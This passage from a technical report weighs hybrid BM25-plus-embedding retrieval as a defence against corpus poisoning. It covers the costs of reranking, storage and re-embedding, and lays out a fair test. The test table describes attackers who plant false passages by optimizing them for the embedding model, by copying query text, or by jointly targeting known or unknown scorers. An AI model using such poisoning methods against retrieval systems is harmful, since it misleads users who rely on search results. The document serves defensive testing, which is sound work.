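A reranker is therefore hundreds of times slower per query than BM25 on this hardware. It also makes BM25 less important for quality. After reranking, candidates from the weighted sum scored within 1.1 points of candidates from BGE-small alone on six of the seven datasets. BM25 is fast enough that a defender might keep it anyway for security.

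Indexing is much faster on graphics processors. Yousefiramandi and Cooney used a single graphics card to embed 113,148 patents in about 25 minutes with an 8-billion-parameter model and 8 minutes with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Query times vary widely even among large models. In tests by Abdallah and colleagues, GTE-Qwen2 averaged 209 milliseconds per query and ReasonIR averaged 38. When retrievers run in parallel, retrieval takes only as long as the slowest one, so adding a fast model to a slow one may add almost no delay.

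Storage grows with the length of the vectors. For MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages, Wang and colleagues list 2.9 GB of text and 36 GB of vectors with 1,024 numbers each. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produces 4,096 numbers per passage, which would take about 145 GB uncompressed. Multi-vector models need far more space per passage. On SciDocs, multi-vector storage took 2.4 GB, compared with 106 MB for single vectors.

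Changing an embedding model means embedding every document again, and an ensemble repeats that work for each model it replaces. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, note that keeping the old index until the new one is ready also doubles storage. BM25 avoids both because it has no model to replace.

In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) proposes an adapter that translates the new model's query vectors into the old model's space, so the old index can stay in use. It recovered 95% to 99% of the new model's recall in Vejendla's tests. Zhao and colleagues argue that an adapter should have to beat the old model, since otherwise the upgrade makes search worse. In their tests, adapters beat the old model on only one of 15 model pairs, by less than half a percentage point of recall. An adapter would also be a poor response to a poisoning attack, because it leaves the planted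 passages' old vectors in the index.

Another option is to embed documents only when a query first needs them. This spreads out the work but doesn't reduce the total if every document must eventually be migrated. Embedding 50 documents during a query added 31 to 187 milliseconds on one graphics card, and more when the card was busy with background work.

### A fair test

The test should compare the current embedding model alone with the combination, on the same full collection, with the same queries, number of retrieved passages and measure of exposure. Adding a stronger embedding model on its own would show whether replacement works as well as combination. Each system should face four attackers with the same number of planted passages:

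| Attacker | How the attacker writes passages | What the result tells the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding-only | Optimizes for the system's embedding model and ignores keywords | Whether the added scorer stops passages tuned to one model |
| Query-copying | Adds the question, some of its words or a paraphrase to a false claim | Whether cheap, plain text wins both rankings |
| Joint, components known | Optimizes for the system's actual scorers and fusion rule | How much protection survives an informed attacker |
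| Joint, components unknown | Optimizes for BM25 and public embedding models outside the system | How much protection depends on the attacker's ignorance |

A defender should test every attacker against every system, which Thornton's study did not do. The attacks need to succeed against the single retriever first, because an attack that fails there can't show whether the combination helps. Planting the same false claims without optimization gives a baseline for how much the optimization adds.

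Planted text can compete for places in the search results and also change the word frequencies and average passage length that BM25 uses. Sung and colleagues kept those statistics at their values from before the poisoning, so that any difference in results came only from the added documents. A test of a live system can let the statistics update, as long as they update for every system compared.

The defender should choose the weight and list length on one set of queries and measure the results on another. To measure search quality, Chauhan and Agarwal suggest using 200 to 400 queries drawn at random from real traffic. In their data, 400 queries would estimate the difference between BM25 and an embedding model to within about 1.6 to 3.5 points. The defender should probably also add queries on subjects an attacker might target, especially those with few genuine documents, and report those results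 separately.

Exposure needs a paired comparison too. Let b be the number of queries exposed only under the single retriever, c the number exposed only under the combination, and n the total. The reduction in exposure and its approximate 95% margin of error are

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\ \pm\ \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If 48 of 400 queries are exposed only under the single retriever and 12 only under the combination, exposure falls by 9 percentage points, plus or minus 3.7. The 12 queries are worth examining separately because the combination created those exposures. Even zero exposed queries out of 400 is compatible with a true exposure rate of up to about 0.9%.

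The defender should report nDCG@10 without an attack alongside exposure to each attacker. Suppose the combination lowers nDCG@10 by one point and cuts exposure to the embedding-only attacker from 80% to 10%, but leaves exposure to the informed joint attacker at 75%. It might be worth deploying against careless attackers, but the defender would still need other protection against capable ones. The defender should repeat the test after changing the embedding model, because a new model changes both the best weight and which poisoned passages succeed.
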